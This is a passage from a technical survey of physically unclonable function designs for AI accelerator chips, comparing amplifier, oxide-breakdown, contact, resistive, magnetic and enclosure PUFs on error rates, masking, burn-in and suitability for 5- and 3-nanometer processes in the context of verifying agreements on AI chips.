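*A 553F2 2-Transistor Amplifier-Based Physically Unclonable Function* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes such a cell, built from two-transistor amplifiers. The transistors run below their threshold voltage, where the gain is high, and four stages were enough to give a clear 0 or 1 in more than 99.9% of cells. The team tested 14 chips from a 180-nanometer process, eight of which had deliberately fast or slow transistors. Under fixed conditions, 1.65% of cells gave a wrong value at least once. Varying the temperature from −40 to 120°C flipped 3.16% of cells, and varying the supply voltage from 0.8 to 1.8 volts flipped 2.01%. As in an SRAM cell, heat shifts both sides together, so the difference between them mostly remains.

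A later design, *ASCH-PUF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a chain of four inverters on a 65-nanometer process. An extra transistor between each cell and the power supply absorbs most changes in the supply voltage.

Amplifier cells recover from noise better than SRAM cells do. An SRAM cell settles into a value at power-up and keeps it. Noise can upset a single reading of an amplifier cell, but the output immediately returns to the correct value because the circuit has only one stable state. Vatalaro and colleagues call these cells monostable and find that they have the lowest error rates of the mismatch-based types before correction. They also work over the widest range of supply voltages, though they often take up more area. Their remaining errors are harder to remove because the circuit is analog.

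Most of this research is aimed at small battery-powered devices, so researchers compete to reduce area and energy. Yang and colleagues' cell uses 11.3 femtojoules per bit and occupies 553 F², where F is the smallest feature size of the process. That is about 18 square micrometers, so a thousand cells would cover roughly 0.02 square millimeters. Neither figure matters on a large accelerator die, which measures about 800 square millimeters. The cell's area on a 3-nanometer process can't be calculated by setting F to 3 nanometers, because the result, 0.005 square micrometers, is a fraction of the size of an ordinary memory cell on that process. For an accelerator, the important question is how many cells give the wrong value and what it takes to find them.

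### Masking, step by step

Masking means finding the unstable cells at enrollment and leaving them out of the key. Reading every cell many times at each extreme of temperature and voltage can identify them, but heating and cooling every chip is expensive. A purpose-built cell allows a cheaper test, in which the chip pushes each cell slightly toward zero and then slightly toward one, as a change in temperature might, and checks whether the output changes.

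Suppose three cells have a skew, or built-in lean toward one, of +20, +3 and −8 millivolts, and the push is 6 millivolts.

1. The chip pushes all the cells toward zero. Their effective skews are now +14, −3 and −14 millivolts, so they read one, zero, zero.
2. It pushes them toward one. The skews become +26, +9 and −2 millivolts, and the cells read one, one, zero.
3. It compares the two readings. Only the middle cell has changed, so the chip discards it.
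4. It records the discarded positions in nonvolatile memory. At later power-ups it reads the map and builds the key from the remaining cells.

To find unstable cells, He and colleagues change the supply voltage of the first inverter in each chain. Switching into test mode unbalances the two supplies, so a controller first rematches them in steps of 1/4,096 of its range. It then reads every cell 64 times at each changed voltage and marks any cell that flips even once. For each marked cell, the chip joins the first two inverters together and compares them with the third, which gives a nearly independent mismatch. It discards the cell only if this arrangement also fails.

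The whole test takes under 4 milliseconds for 4,096 cells and discards 31% of them. He and colleagues then saw no errors from −20 to 125°C and from 0.7 to 1.4 volts. They report an error rate below 1.77 × 10⁻⁹, which is one divided by the number of readings.

A larger push catches more unstable cells but also discards more good ones. If the skews are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and noise is ignored, a push of size *b* discards a share of 2Φ(*b*/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A push of 0.4σ discards 31% of cells, and one of 1σ discards 68%. In He and colleagues' simulation, a 6-millivolt push caught every cell that would flip between −40 and 125°C, and about two-thirds of the cells it caught were truly unstable. Other designs are less precise. Liu (2021), in *Study on High Stability and Low Energy SRAM-Based Physically Unclonable Function*, had to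 discard 67.4% of the cells on a 130-nanometer chip to eliminate errors.

Even with a high discard rate, an accelerator needs few extra cells. At 31%, a 256-bit key needs 371 cells on average, so about half of all chips with exactly 371 cells would fall short. With 450 cells, fewer than one chip in ten million would, provided that the discard rate stays the same from chip to chip. The map takes one bit per cell. These figures assume that each cell is equally likely to favor 0 or 1. Masking increases any bias toward one value, because cells that favor the less common value tend to be closer to balance, so more of them are discarded. In the same normal model, if 62.7% of cells favor 1, as in the microcontrollers that Wang and colleagues measured, a push of 0.4σ raises the share among the remaining cells to about 67%. A designer therefore has to estimate the min-entropy after masking.

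He and colleagues also tried running the test at every power-up and keeping the map in ordinary SRAM, which removes the need for nonvolatile storage. This discarded 35% of cells. A borderline cell can still pass at one power-up and fail at the next, which changes the key, so a server collects the values of all the cells at enrollment. That would suit a company that checks its own devices, but not an accelerator whose signatures rival governments must check against one permanent public key.

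### Majority voting and burn-in

Majority voting needs no factory test. The chip reads each cell several times and keeps the most common value. If a cell is wrong in 10% of readings, a vote of 11 readings is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting hardly helps a nearly balanced cell, since the same vote is still wrong 37% of the time if the cell is wrong in 45% of readings. If heat has reversed the value a cell usually gives, voting returns the wrong value. Voting over 11 readings reduced the share of unstable cells in Yang and colleagues' chips from 1.65% to 0.05% under fixed conditions, but it could not fix the 3.16% of cells that flipped with temperature.

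When a factory chooses which cells to mask by reading them many times at room temperature, it also misses cells that fail at other temperatures. Yang and colleagues found that this masking reduced errors at −40 and 120°C by only 15.6%. When they also pushed the cells during the test, the reduction reached 60%.

During burn-in, the factory runs the cells at a high voltage or temperature so that they wear unevenly and their mismatch grows. In Liu's other 130-nanometer design, fast-moving electrons damage selected transistors and raise their threshold voltages, an effect called hot carrier injection. After 10 minutes of this stress, Liu found no errors in 5,120 cells between −40 and 120°C, without discarding any.

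| Method | Test chip | Factory time | Data to store | Cells discarded | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over 11 readings | Yang and colleagues, 180 nm | None | None | None | 0.05% of cells unstable, fixed conditions only |
| Masking with a push | He and colleagues, 65 nm | Under 4 ms for 4,096 cells | Map of cells | 31% | None seen, −20 to 125°C |
| Masking with a push | Liu, 130 nm | No temperature sweep | Map of cells | 67.4% | None seen, −40 to 120°C |
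| Burn-in | Liu, 130 nm | 10 minutes | None | None | None seen, −40 to 120°C |

Burn-in takes ten minutes, which is a long time on a factory tester, and He and colleagues consider it a drawback that every chip must go through it. This matters less for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars than for a cheap sensor, especially if the manufacturer already stresses its chips to screen out early failures.

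Both NVIDIA and Marvell have filed patents on burn-in. NVIDIA's *Stability of bit generating cells through aging* describes reading each cell, forcing it into the opposite state and then stressing it. The stress weakens the transistors that are switched on, which in the opposite state are the ones that would pull the cell toward the wrong value. Marvell's *Feedback-reinforced accelerated aging for improved PUF stability* (Hunt-Schroeder and Xia, 2026) instead describes holding each cell in its preferred state during the stress. The two methods are consistent because whether weakening a transistor helps depends on its role in the cell.

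Burn-in creates a new way to attack the chip. In one version of NVIDIA's circuit, the burn-in values arrive through the chip's test port. If that port still worked after the chip left the factory, an owner could wear the cells in the wrong direction and erase the chip's identity, or perhaps try to write a chosen one.

### Why older tests fit advanced processes badly

Earlier PUF designs shifted a cell's behavior by changing its supply voltage, the voltage of the silicon body beneath its transistors, or the capacitance on its wires. *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm* (Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues, 2024), the paper on NVIDIA's test chip, calls these methods inconvenient on advanced processes because of layout effects and strict design rules.

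A layout effect is a change in a transistor's behavior caused by its surroundings, such as the distance to the edge of a doped region or the mechanical strain from neighboring structures. The two sides of a PUF cell should differ only by chance. If the designer adds a test capacitor or an extra supply line to one side, every copy of the cell may be biased toward the same value, which reduces the key's entropy. Design rules make it harder to restore the symmetry because they confine shapes to fixed grids and patterns. Foundries relax some of these rules for their own SRAM cells but generally not for customers' cells.

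The body-voltage method is also less effective in FinFETs. Yang and colleagues changed the body voltage by up to 0.3 volts in either direction, which works well on a flat transistor. The body has little influence in a FinFET, where the gate surrounds the channel on three sides, and even less in a nanosheet transistor. High test voltages are also risky because the insulating layers are thinner. One SRAM-based design needed an extra test at 1.6 volts, which He and colleagues doubt newer processes could tolerate.

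NVIDIA's patent describes a push that avoids most of these difficulties. In one cell, a p-type current mirror, a circuit that copies a current, pulls the output up while an n-type mirror pulls it down. Each mirror normally has a ratio of, for example, 32 to 1. During the test, a three-bit digital code adds up to seven units to one mirror's ratio, strengthening that mirror by as much as 22%. The chip records the outputs, repeats the test with the opposing mirror and compares the results. Adding identical units suits a FinFET process, where transistor widths come in whole fins. In another version, the adjustable parts disconnect during normal use, so any imbalance in them can't affect the key.

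The bias used to test cells for stability can also come from outside the cells. The patent *Structures and methods for deriving stable physical unclonable functions from semiconductor devices* applies it in the sense amplifier, the circuit that reads the cells. When the amplifier favors zeros, any cell that still reads as one is stable, and making it favor ones identifies the stable zeros. The cells need no extra parts and can stay symmetric, but the shared amplifier must be well balanced after the test, or it will bias its readings of all the cells.

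### The 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer chips

NVIDIA's test chip is the most directly relevant because NVIDIA designs accelerators. It carries two PUF designs at 5 nanometers. Kudva and colleagues find unstable cells by comparing the output with and without a small disturbance to one stage of the cell, then mask those cells. Masking reduced the two designs' error rates 23-fold and 39-fold. The chip still uses error correction, but masking simplifies it. Both the helper data, which are stored in on-chip fuses, and the correction circuit grow more than proportionally with the number of errors.

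The reliability of a key depends on the PUF's initial error rate as well as the reduction factor. If a PUF started with an error rate of 5%, a 23-fold reduction would leave 0.22%, and 43% of uncorrected 256-bit keys would still contain an error. If it started at 0.5%, a 39-fold reduction would leave 0.013%, and about 3% of uncorrected keys would contain an error. The correction circuit could be much smaller in both cases, but it would still be needed.

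NVIDIA's patent describes two types of cell, which may be the two on the chip, though the only evidence is that the number matches. One is the current-mirror cell, and the other is an edge-chasing oscillator, in which two signal edges circulate in the same loop until one catches the other. Each edge passes through every inverter on every lap, so random noise averages out while the fixed differences accumulate. Adjustable current sources provide the push in this cell by slowing or speeding one edge.

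The Vermont and Marvell team built its PUF on TSMC's 3-nanometer FinFET process. *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024) reports about one wrong bit in 29,000. This error rate is far lower than the few percent typical of SRAM at room temperature, but an uncorrected 256-bit key would still fail about once in 113 attempts. The typical requirement cited by He and colleagues is one failure in a million, which for a 256-bit key means a bit error rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

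This PUF can also destroy itself. The chip applies 2.5 volts to lines whose transistors normally run on less than one, according to *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024). The large current pushes metal atoms out of the narrowest wires until the wires break, and the voltage punctures the insulation under the transistors' gates. Hunt-Schroeder told Moore that the idea came from reports of researchers cloning SRAM PUFs with an electron microscope. In an interview with Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, the team suggested that a recycler could trigger the destruction with a command, or that the chip could trigger it when someone tampers with its case.

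Under an agreement on AI chips, self-destruction could retire a chip's identity. An inspector could watch an accelerator erase its PUF, and nobody could sign as that chip again unless they had already copied the key. The accelerator could still compute unless its firmware requires the key to start. As a defense against theft, self-destruction needs power and a working tamper sensor, so it cannot protect a chip that an attacker takes apart while it is switched off. Anyone who can send the command could also permanently disable the chip's identity.

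Samsung's chip is the most informative about what comes after FinFETs. *An Efficient Vth-Tilting PUF Design in 3nm GAA and 8nm FinFET Technologies* (Karpinskyy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one design built on two processes. "Vth" is the threshold voltage, and tilting it is another form of push. GAA stands for gate-all-around, the type of transistor that includes nanosheets. Some citations wrongly give the FinFET version as 3 nanometers instead of 8. Each die holds six PUF blocks, and the team tested dies with deliberately fast and slow transistors under a range of operating conditions. The use of the same approach on both kinds of transistor is encouraging for TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which also uses nanosheets, but Samsung's process has its own layout rules and sources of mismatch.

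No silicon results for a PUF at 2 nanometers seem to have been published yet. The *2026 Technical Program* (2026) of the VLSI Symposium, one of the main conferences for new circuits, has a session on random number generators but none on PUFs.

### A cell that software can place

All these designs need a custom array with its own reading circuits. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizable PUF Design with Library Characterization for Secure Storage in Edge Devices*, try to avoid that with a PUF cell that behaves like any other logic gate in a designer's library. The cell is an inverter chain with two added transistors, one that pushes it toward 1 and one that pushes it toward 0. Both take ordinary digital signals. Earlier cells of this kind used analog voltages, which can pick up interference while crossing a busy digital block. Because the new cell has the height and description files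 of a standard gate, design software can place and wire it automatically.

Lee and colleagues combined these cells with an AES encryption circuit. The PUF added at most 5.72% to the area. Fewer than 30% of cells failed the push test, and changes in voltage and temperature then flipped a few tens of bits per million. With masking and optional voting over three readings, the keys contained no errors. But they designed the cell for a 65-nanometer process and evaluated it only by simulation.

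The approach would be attractive for an accelerator because the cells could sit inside the security block, with no separate array for an attacker to find. However, automatic placement may give each cell different neighbors and wiring, creating layout effects that are the same on every chip, and this risk grows at newer nodes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier synthesizable PUFs lost randomness in this way. Moving to 5 nanometers would still require redrawing the cell under stricter rules and measuring real chips, so the approach would save work in integrating the PUF but not in validating it.

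### From a test chip to a product

Reports of a "zero" error rate do not rule out rare bad cells. Liu's bound after burn-in, below 3.90 × 10⁻⁷, corresponds to about 500 readings of each of 5,120 cells. Rereading the same good cells improves the bound but does not reveal rare bad cells on other chips. Even if 5,120 cells show no errors, the true share of bad cells could be as high as one in 1,700 at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one 256-bit key in seven would contain a bad cell. Only a test of many more cells, on many chips from different production lots, can rule this out. Until such a test is done, a manufacturer shipping millions of accelerators would be wise to keep some error correction in addition to even the best masking.

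Volume production could also change the share of cells that masking discards. Yang, Karpinskyy and their colleagues tested deliberately fast and slow chips, which cover part of this risk by imitating the extremes of a process but don't reproduce every fault that appears over years of manufacturing. A chip with too few cells left after masking is defective. Spare cells add little to a chip's cost, but the designer has to decide how many to include before the first production wafer is made.

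Lifetime is also uncertain, because masking removes cells that are close to balance on the day of the test, but wear can move other cells toward balance later. The push must therefore be large enough to account for years of aging as well as heat, and laboratories can only estimate that aging by speeding it up.

None of the three advanced designs is known to be in a product. Hunt-Schroeder and Xia told Seven Days in 2024 that they didn't know how or when they would bring theirs to market, although Marvell was paying for the research. Marvell didn't name a product in its account from that year either, and it described a further design, which would let the owner replace a compromised key, as a proposal. NVIDIA has shown that it can build PUFs at 5 nanometers, but the 2025 security study of its GPUs found their identity keys in fuses.

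## Other PUF types and the process steps they need

SRAM cells and purpose-built transistor circuits compare two nearly equal quantities at every reading, so the result can change between readings when the two are very close. Most other PUF types fix each bit only once, when an insulating layer either breaks down or stays intact, or a metal connection either forms or fails. The two outcomes differ so much electrically that heat and noise rarely cause a misreading, so error rates are usually much lower. But the foundry or the packaging company often has to add something to its process, and the bit becomes a lasting physical feature that an attacker might be able to find.

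### Oxide breakdown

The gate of a transistor sits on a very thin insulating layer, the gate oxide. High voltage creates defects, called traps, at random places in this layer. Electrons can hop from trap to trap, and once enough traps lie close together, the oxide breaks down and the current through it rises sharply. An oxide-breakdown PUF applies high voltage to two identical transistors at the same time and takes its bit from whichever breaks down first.

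eMemory, a Taiwanese company that licenses memory designs, sells such a PUF under the name NeoPUF. Chuang (2024), in *Quantum Tunneling PUF*, a book from eMemory's subsidiary PUFsecurity, explains how each cell gets its value:

1. The chip applies the same high voltage to both gates, and traps build up in both oxides.
2. A conducting path forms in one oxide, for example the left one, and current starts to flow.
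3. The current passes through another transistor that acts as a limiter. The voltage across the pair drops, so the right oxide almost always survives.
4. The limiter also stops the path from growing. Without it, the current would heat the oxide, the heat would create more traps, and the extra traps would carry more current until the oxide ruptured completely.
5. At every later reading, the chip measures the current. A path on the left gives a zero and a path on the right gives a one.

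Fewer than five cells in a million have two paths. NeoPUF measures only one side of each pair and compares its current with a fixed reference, so even these cells give a stable zero. If the chip compared the two sides with each other, such a cell could change its value between readings.

The path is permanent in practice, because a working accelerator never comes close to the temperatures reported to undo it. PUFsecurity's publications give different figures for that temperature: 400°C in Chuang's book, 600°C in *The Quantum Tunneling Mechanism of NeoPUF* and 700°C in *NeoPUF, A Reliable and Non-traceable Quantum Tunneling PUF*.

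The sources also disagree about where the randomness comes from. According to the two shorter articles, the oxide that left the factory with more defects breaks first, so the bit reflects manufacturing variation. Chuang's book attributes the randomness more to the breakdown process, which takes a random time even in identical transistors. Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues, of imec and KU Leuven in Belgium, attribute it to both. To the extent that Chuang is right, the cell works like a random number generator that writes its output into an antifuse, so it is a PUF only in a loose sense.

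### Near-zero errors and a high voltage

The best-documented result comes from a 40-nanometer chip. *A Physically Unclonable Function Using Soft Oxide Breakdown Featuring 0% Native BER* (2019) reports 10,000 readings of 10,000 cells without an error at supply voltages of 1 volt and above. The normal supply for that process is 0.9 volts, so the error-free result applies to voltages slightly above normal. The cells became less stable at lower voltages and higher temperatures, partly because of imbalances in the circuit that reads them.

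In Chuang's tests of NeoPUF, no bits changed between −40 and 175°C, or after 1,000 hours of accelerated aging. Chuang worked on the 40-nanometer chip before joining PUFsecurity, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. As with the transistor circuits, finding no errors in a sample does not rule out rare bad cells.

The bits are also close to ideal as key material. Chuang estimates a min-entropy of 0.98 bits per cell, so 256 cells would hold about 251 bits. The bits are ready as soon as the chip has power, so the chip can use the key to check the first firmware it loads. An SRAM PUF that corrects its errors in software can't do this, because the chip has to load that software first, but one that corrects them in hardware can.

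The cell uses ordinary transistors, so oxide breakdown needs no additional mask. *A PUF scheme using competing oxide rupture* (2018) describes eMemory's first version, which used an ordinary low-power 55-nanometer process as well as one with embedded flash memory. The difficulty is that foundries design gate oxides to last for years at the logic supply voltage, which is below one volt on advanced processes, so breaking one within a reasonable time takes several times that voltage.

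A circuit called a charge pump produces the higher voltage on the chip by charging capacitors and stacking their voltages. Its transistors have to withstand that voltage, which gets harder at each node as the insulating layers become thinner. An eMemory article on the trade site Design & Reuse explains that the pump needs larger transistors on N5 and N4, and that leakage currents make it even harder to design. eMemory addresses this with a memory cell that divides the voltage internally. Synopsys' *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP* describes a similar conflict between keeping the block small and supplying enough current to program it. A somewhat larger pump would add very little to the area of an accelerator chip.

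TSMC has shown that controlled breakdown works at 5 nanometers. In *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory*, Chou, Li and colleagues report an error rate below one in a billion and data retention of ten years at 125°C. But the user of a memory chooses which cells to break, while a PUF needs two oxides that are equally likely to break first, and there seem to be no published measurements of this at 5 or 3 nanometers. eMemory (2024) announced that an antifuse memory containing its PUF had qualified on TSMC's N4P process without additional masks. eMemory (2025) announced N3P qualification for the memory alone, which Electronics World distinguishes from the version with the PUF.

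### Whether a permanent bit is a stored bit

Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, points out that imec's PUF uses the same oxide breakdown as some nonvolatile memories. This calls into question the main advantage PUFs are supposed to have over fuses, which is that an unpowered chip holds no readable key.

Schrijen and van der Leest (2025), writing for the competitor Synopsys in *The Competitive Advantage of SRAM PUF Technology*, make the objection most forcefully. They say that PUFs based on OTP memory change the silicon to program a key, which exposes them to the same physical attacks as the memory. They add that these PUFs depend on the process, need non-standard components, assume perfect entropy and usually lack error correction.

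Two of these complaints are valid. The cell must be redesigned and tested for each process, and relying on a zero error rate without any correction is risky. The complaint about non-standard components is weakened by a design that needs no additional masks on N4P, although the high-voltage circuits are unusual in a logic chip. The entropy complaint also looks weak if Chuang's estimate of 0.98 bits holds on other processes.

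In reply to the main objection, PUFsecurity says that the cell stores no electric charge and that the traps are atomic-scale defects, too small for anyone to trace once the power is off. Chuang supports this with electron-microscope images in which a zero and a one look the same, and with a cross-section of a broken oxide in which no path is visible. Infrared images of a running chip didn't reveal the bits either, though they did show activity in another circuit.

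A few images that show no visible difference are weak evidence that no method can detect one. Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop the 40-nanometer design, recovered more than 99.9% of the bits from a 28-nanometer version by physical inspection. They examined one sample of imec's design, and NeoPUF's layout may protect it better. But a buyer should no longer accept the general claim that oxide breakdown leaves no detectable trace.

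For an accelerator, the fairest comparison is with a chip that generates its own random key and burns it into antifuses. The oxide-breakdown PUF has two useful but modest advantages over that chip. It needs no separate random number generator, and the key doesn't pass through a register on its way into the cells. But like the antifuses, it has the weakness that its values are set in a single step at the factory. NeoPUF's two transistors have separate terminals, so a manufacturer that stressed only one of them could presumably write a key it already knew. A rival government would want some assurance that this hadn't happened. A manufacturer has no such direct way to choose the value of an ordinary SRAM cell.

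### Contacts and vias that form by chance

A chip's wiring lies in layers above the transistors, connected by vertical metal plugs. A plug that reaches down to a transistor is called a contact, and one that joins two wiring layers is called a via. The foundry makes each by etching a hole through the insulation and filling it with metal. Very small holes sometimes fail to reach the layer below, so the foundry's design rules set a minimum size.

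A contact or via PUF deliberately breaks this rule by using holes drawn so small that about half of them fail. The chip later tests whether a small current flows through each hole, reading a one if it does and a zero if it doesn't. A complete plug and a gap have such different resistances that temperature barely affects the reading. A partly formed plug may have a resistance near the boundary between one and zero, so the chip has to find and exclude cells with such plugs.

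A contact-based design by Jeon, Baek and colleagues (2020) has an error rate below 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ without an error-correcting code, according to Lee and colleagues, who designed the PUF cell that software can place automatically. At that limit, about one uncorrected 256-bit key in 170,000 would fail. This is close to the typical requirement of one in a million, and the true rate could be lower than the limit.

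Keeping the ones and zeros in balance is harder. Suppose the effective hole size is normally distributed and a plug forms whenever a hole exceeds some threshold. If the average hole is exactly at the threshold, half of the plugs form. If the process then drifts so that the average hole is a quarter of a standard deviation larger, 60% form, and the min-entropy falls from 1 bit per cell to 0.74. The same drift would hardly affect an oxide-breakdown PUF, because it would change both sides of each pair.

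A designer can restore the balance by pairing the contacts and using only the pairs in which exactly one plug formed. After the drift, 48% of pairs would qualify, and in each the plug would be equally likely to be in either contact. The chip would need more than twice as many pairs as key bits and a stored list of the usable ones, which is a small overhead on an accelerator.

The foundry's rules are a more serious obstacle. Before manufacturing a chip, the foundry runs software that checks the layout against thousands of design rules. A contact PUF fails this check by design, so the customer would have to ask for a waiver. Foundries make exceptions for their own SRAM cells, which they test extensively and reuse in many products. They have much less reason to make one for a PUF that only one customer wants.

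The aims of the foundry and the PUF designer also conflict after production starts. Process engineers keep working to make small contacts form more reliably, and each improvement moves the PUF's output closer to all ones. At 5 and 3 nanometers, foundries also restrict contacts to a few permitted shapes and adjust the mask patterns in software so that the contact holes print as intended. The adjustment would have to skip the PUF's holes.

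A designer could avoid the waiver by drawing vias of legal size and comparing their small differences in resistance. But this would bring back the near ties that the missing connections were meant to prevent, and the chip would need a more precise measuring circuit. A contact PUF could probably work on an advanced process if the foundry chose to develop it. A customer can't simply add one to a 5- or 3-nanometer accelerator today, and there seem to be no published measurements at those nodes.

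### Resistive memory

Resistive memory (ReRAM) stores bits in a thin film between two metal electrodes. One voltage creates a conducting filament through the film, and another breaks it. The filaments differ slightly in shape, so resistance varies from cell to cell, and a PUF can turn these differences into bits.

The film and its electrodes are not part of standard CMOS. The foundry has to deposit and pattern them among the wiring layers, and Lee and colleagues count the higher manufacturing cost as a drawback. *A Strong Physically Unclonable Function With >2⁸⁰ CRPs and <1.4% BER* (Mahmoodi, Fahimi and colleagues, 2020) describes one example, in which each device has 1.5 nanometers of aluminum oxide and 30 nanometers of titanium oxide between electrodes made of aluminum, titanium and titanium nitride. The devices form a 64 by 64 grid with wires 250 nanometers wide, which is very coarse by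 the standards of an accelerator.

Mahmoodi and colleagues' PUF uses the devices as manufactured, without creating filaments. A challenge selects a set of rows and two columns, and the circuit compares the currents in the columns. Heat changes each current at a different rate, so one can overtake the other as the chip warms. The team therefore recorded the responses at 25, 45 and 65°C and compared later readings with the record for the nearest temperature. This reduced the error rate to about 1.4%, or an estimated 0.7% at a higher reading voltage. However, this is a strong PUF, and an accelerator needs an exact key.

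Two other designs, which Lee and colleagues cite as examples of PUFs with extra fabrication steps, are closer to what an accelerator would need. Yoshimoto, Katoh and colleagues (2016) reported a 40-nanometer ReRAM PUF for embedded chips with an error rate below 0.5% after ten years at 125°C, a figure that presumably comes from accelerated aging. That is a demanding temperature, and the result compares well with SRAM. The PUF would still need error correction, because at a 0.5% error rate, about 72% of uncorrected 256-bit keys would contain an error.

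Pang, Gao and colleagues (2019) brought the error rate before correction below 6 × 10⁻⁶, so at most about one uncorrected key in 650 would fail. Their PUF is also reconfigurable, meaning that the chip can reprogram the cells to produce a new response, which would be valuable if a key leaked. Under an agreement on AI chips, it would also let an owner discard an accelerator's certified identity, unless the chip restricted who could trigger the reprogramming.

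### Magnetic memory

Magnetic memory (MRAM) stores bits in magnetic tunnel junctions. Each junction has two magnetic layers separated by an insulating barrier, and its resistance depends on whether the layers are magnetized in the same or opposite directions. Like ReRAM, MRAM requires materials and masks that ordinary logic does not.

In *Concealable and Bit Error-Free Breakdown-Based Physical Unclonable Functions Using Magnetic Tunnel Junctions*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) combined this memory with the idea behind oxide breakdown. They applied a voltage pulse with a chosen probability of breaking the barrier in each junction. A broken junction represents a one and an unbroken junction a zero. They built a 64-by-64-cell array and read it 10,000 times at 125°C without a bit error.

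An unbroken junction still works as a memory cell, so the chip can set its magnetic state to hide the PUF's response and restore it later. The team did this 1,000 times at 125°C, again without errors. Hiding the response helps with the problem of a permanent bit, because an attacker who read the concealed array electrically wouldn't get the key. It may not stop an attacker who could physically distinguish a broken barrier from an intact one.

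Relying on a target probability creates the same problem as the undersized contacts have. If the pulse breaks 60% of the junctions instead of 50%, the bits become biased. But the manufacturer can adjust the pulse for each batch, whereas a contact's size is fixed once the foundry has made the mask.

Neither ReRAM nor MRAM is a practical choice for the main die of an accelerator today. Foundries have offered embedded versions mainly at nodes from about 40 to 12 nanometers, where they replace flash memory in microcontrollers and automotive chips. They do not appear to be standard options on the N5, N4P, N3E or N3P processes. Moyer includes a ReRAM company, Crossbar, in a list of PUF vendors but places it well behind the main supplier of SRAM PUFs.

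An accelerator maker could put a small chip made on an older process in the same package and use its ReRAM or MRAM for the PUF. The key would then identify the small chip. An attacker might remove that chip and connect it to something else, so the designer would have to protect the link between the two chips or surround both with a tamper-sensitive barrier.

### Coatings and enclosures

None of these circuits can detect whether somebody has opened the package. A coating PUF, an early attempt to solve this, covers the chip with a protective layer, and the chip measures the layer's electrical properties from underneath. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes how later designs moved to foils and covers that enclose a larger area. One type of foil contains two layers of electrodes between two shielding layers. A circuit inside measures the capacitance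 between the electrodes, which differs slightly from foil to foil, and turns these differences into a key.

Older tamper-responsive enclosures measure a mesh continuously and erase their secrets if the reading crosses a threshold. They must do this from the day the device leaves a trusted factory, even when it is switched off, so they need a battery. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) identifies the battery as a limit on the device's lifetime. An enclosure PUF needs no battery because there is nothing to erase. If an attacker drills through the foil while the power is off, the capacitances change, and the device can't reconstruct its key at the next power-up.

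The device usually uses the key from the enclosure to decrypt its other keys and secrets, which it stores in encrypted form. An accelerator could protect its identity key this way, so that the chip could no longer sign an attestation report after someone opened its enclosure.

Attacks are hard to distinguish from environmental changes, because heat and humidity also alter the capacitances and the device needs error correction to cope with them. For example, suppose that normal temperature changes alter 5% of the bits and a fine drill hole alters 8%. A code that corrects 10% of the bits will also repair the damage from the drill, and the attacker will get the key. A code that corrects only 6% will make the key unrecoverable after drilling, but an unusually hot day could disable an accelerator that nobody has tampered with.

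The "wiretap channel" in the 2022 paper's title is a mathematical model of a sender who wants a receiver to understand a message while an eavesdropper on a noisier line learns nothing. Here the intact device is the receiver, and the attacker with a damaged enclosure is the eavesdropper. The model works only if tampering always adds more noise than the environment does, which designers have to establish by measuring real enclosures.

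Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verifying an agreement that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. An enclosure PUF would let the verifier notice signs of tampering remotely, because an accelerator that had been tampered with would stop signing. An inspector would still have to visit to find out why, because an accelerator with a broken power supply would also stop signing.

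### The limits of an enclosure PUF

Petrie and Aarne identify several problems with using such an enclosure around an accelerator. Generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. An attacker who opened the enclosure while the accelerator was running might therefore reach the key before the next PUF reading. The obvious solution is to add active sensors that operate while the chip has power. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* likewise pairs the PUF with faster run-time protection.

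The key is also exposed while the chip is using it, as with any other PUF. Unlike a circuit on the die, an enclosure could be designed so that an attacker can't probe the relevant wires and registers without first destroying the PUF. But this protects a key already in a register only if the active sensors also erase the key in time.

Losing the key does not necessarily stop the accelerator from computing. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting something it can't run without, such as its firmware or the settings that tune its circuits. Firmware is the weaker option because many chips use the same firmware, so an attacker could use one unencrypted copy on all of them. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. Settings unique to each chip would be harder to replace, though an attacker might be able to work out the tuning procedure.

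Then there is cooling. Petrie and Aarne cite a heat output of up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200, and all of it has to pass through the protected boundary. They consider several arrangements:

- The barrier can lie between the chip and its cooler, if it is very thin and conducts heat well.
- With air cooling, the enclosure needs openings. A metal foam could let air through while blocking a straight path for a probe.
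- With liquid cooling, the pipes can pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside can transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

Each of these affects the PUF as well as the chip's temperature. A thin barrier above a hot die would undergo large temperature changes whenever the workload changed, making its readings harder to correct. Moving the barrier further away would reduce this problem but leave more openings to protect.

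A larger enclosure is easier to design, because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but it is harder to maintain. If 5% of accelerators needed a repair each year, the chance of having to open an enclosure that year would be 5% with one accelerator inside, about 34% with eight, and about 98% with the 72 in one of NVIDIA's large racks. Every repair would destroy the key, and someone the verifier trusts would have to enroll the enclosure again. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rest could continue working after a few failures.

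They also think nation-state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. An enclosure PUF could still be worthwhile if it made each attack slow and expensive, since a government that wanted to hide a large training run would have to repeat the attack on thousands of accelerators. It would complement a PUF on the die, and the device could require keys from both before it signed anything, so that transplanting the chip or opening the enclosure would not be enough on its own.

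### Comparison by process step

The error rates below come from different tests, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. "None seen" means no errors appeared in a finite number of readings. The last column applies to the main die of an accelerator made on one of TSMC's current 5- or 3-nanometer processes.

| PUF type | What someone must add | Reported error rate before correction | Smallest node shown | Possible at 5 or 3 nm today? |
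|---|---|---|---|---|
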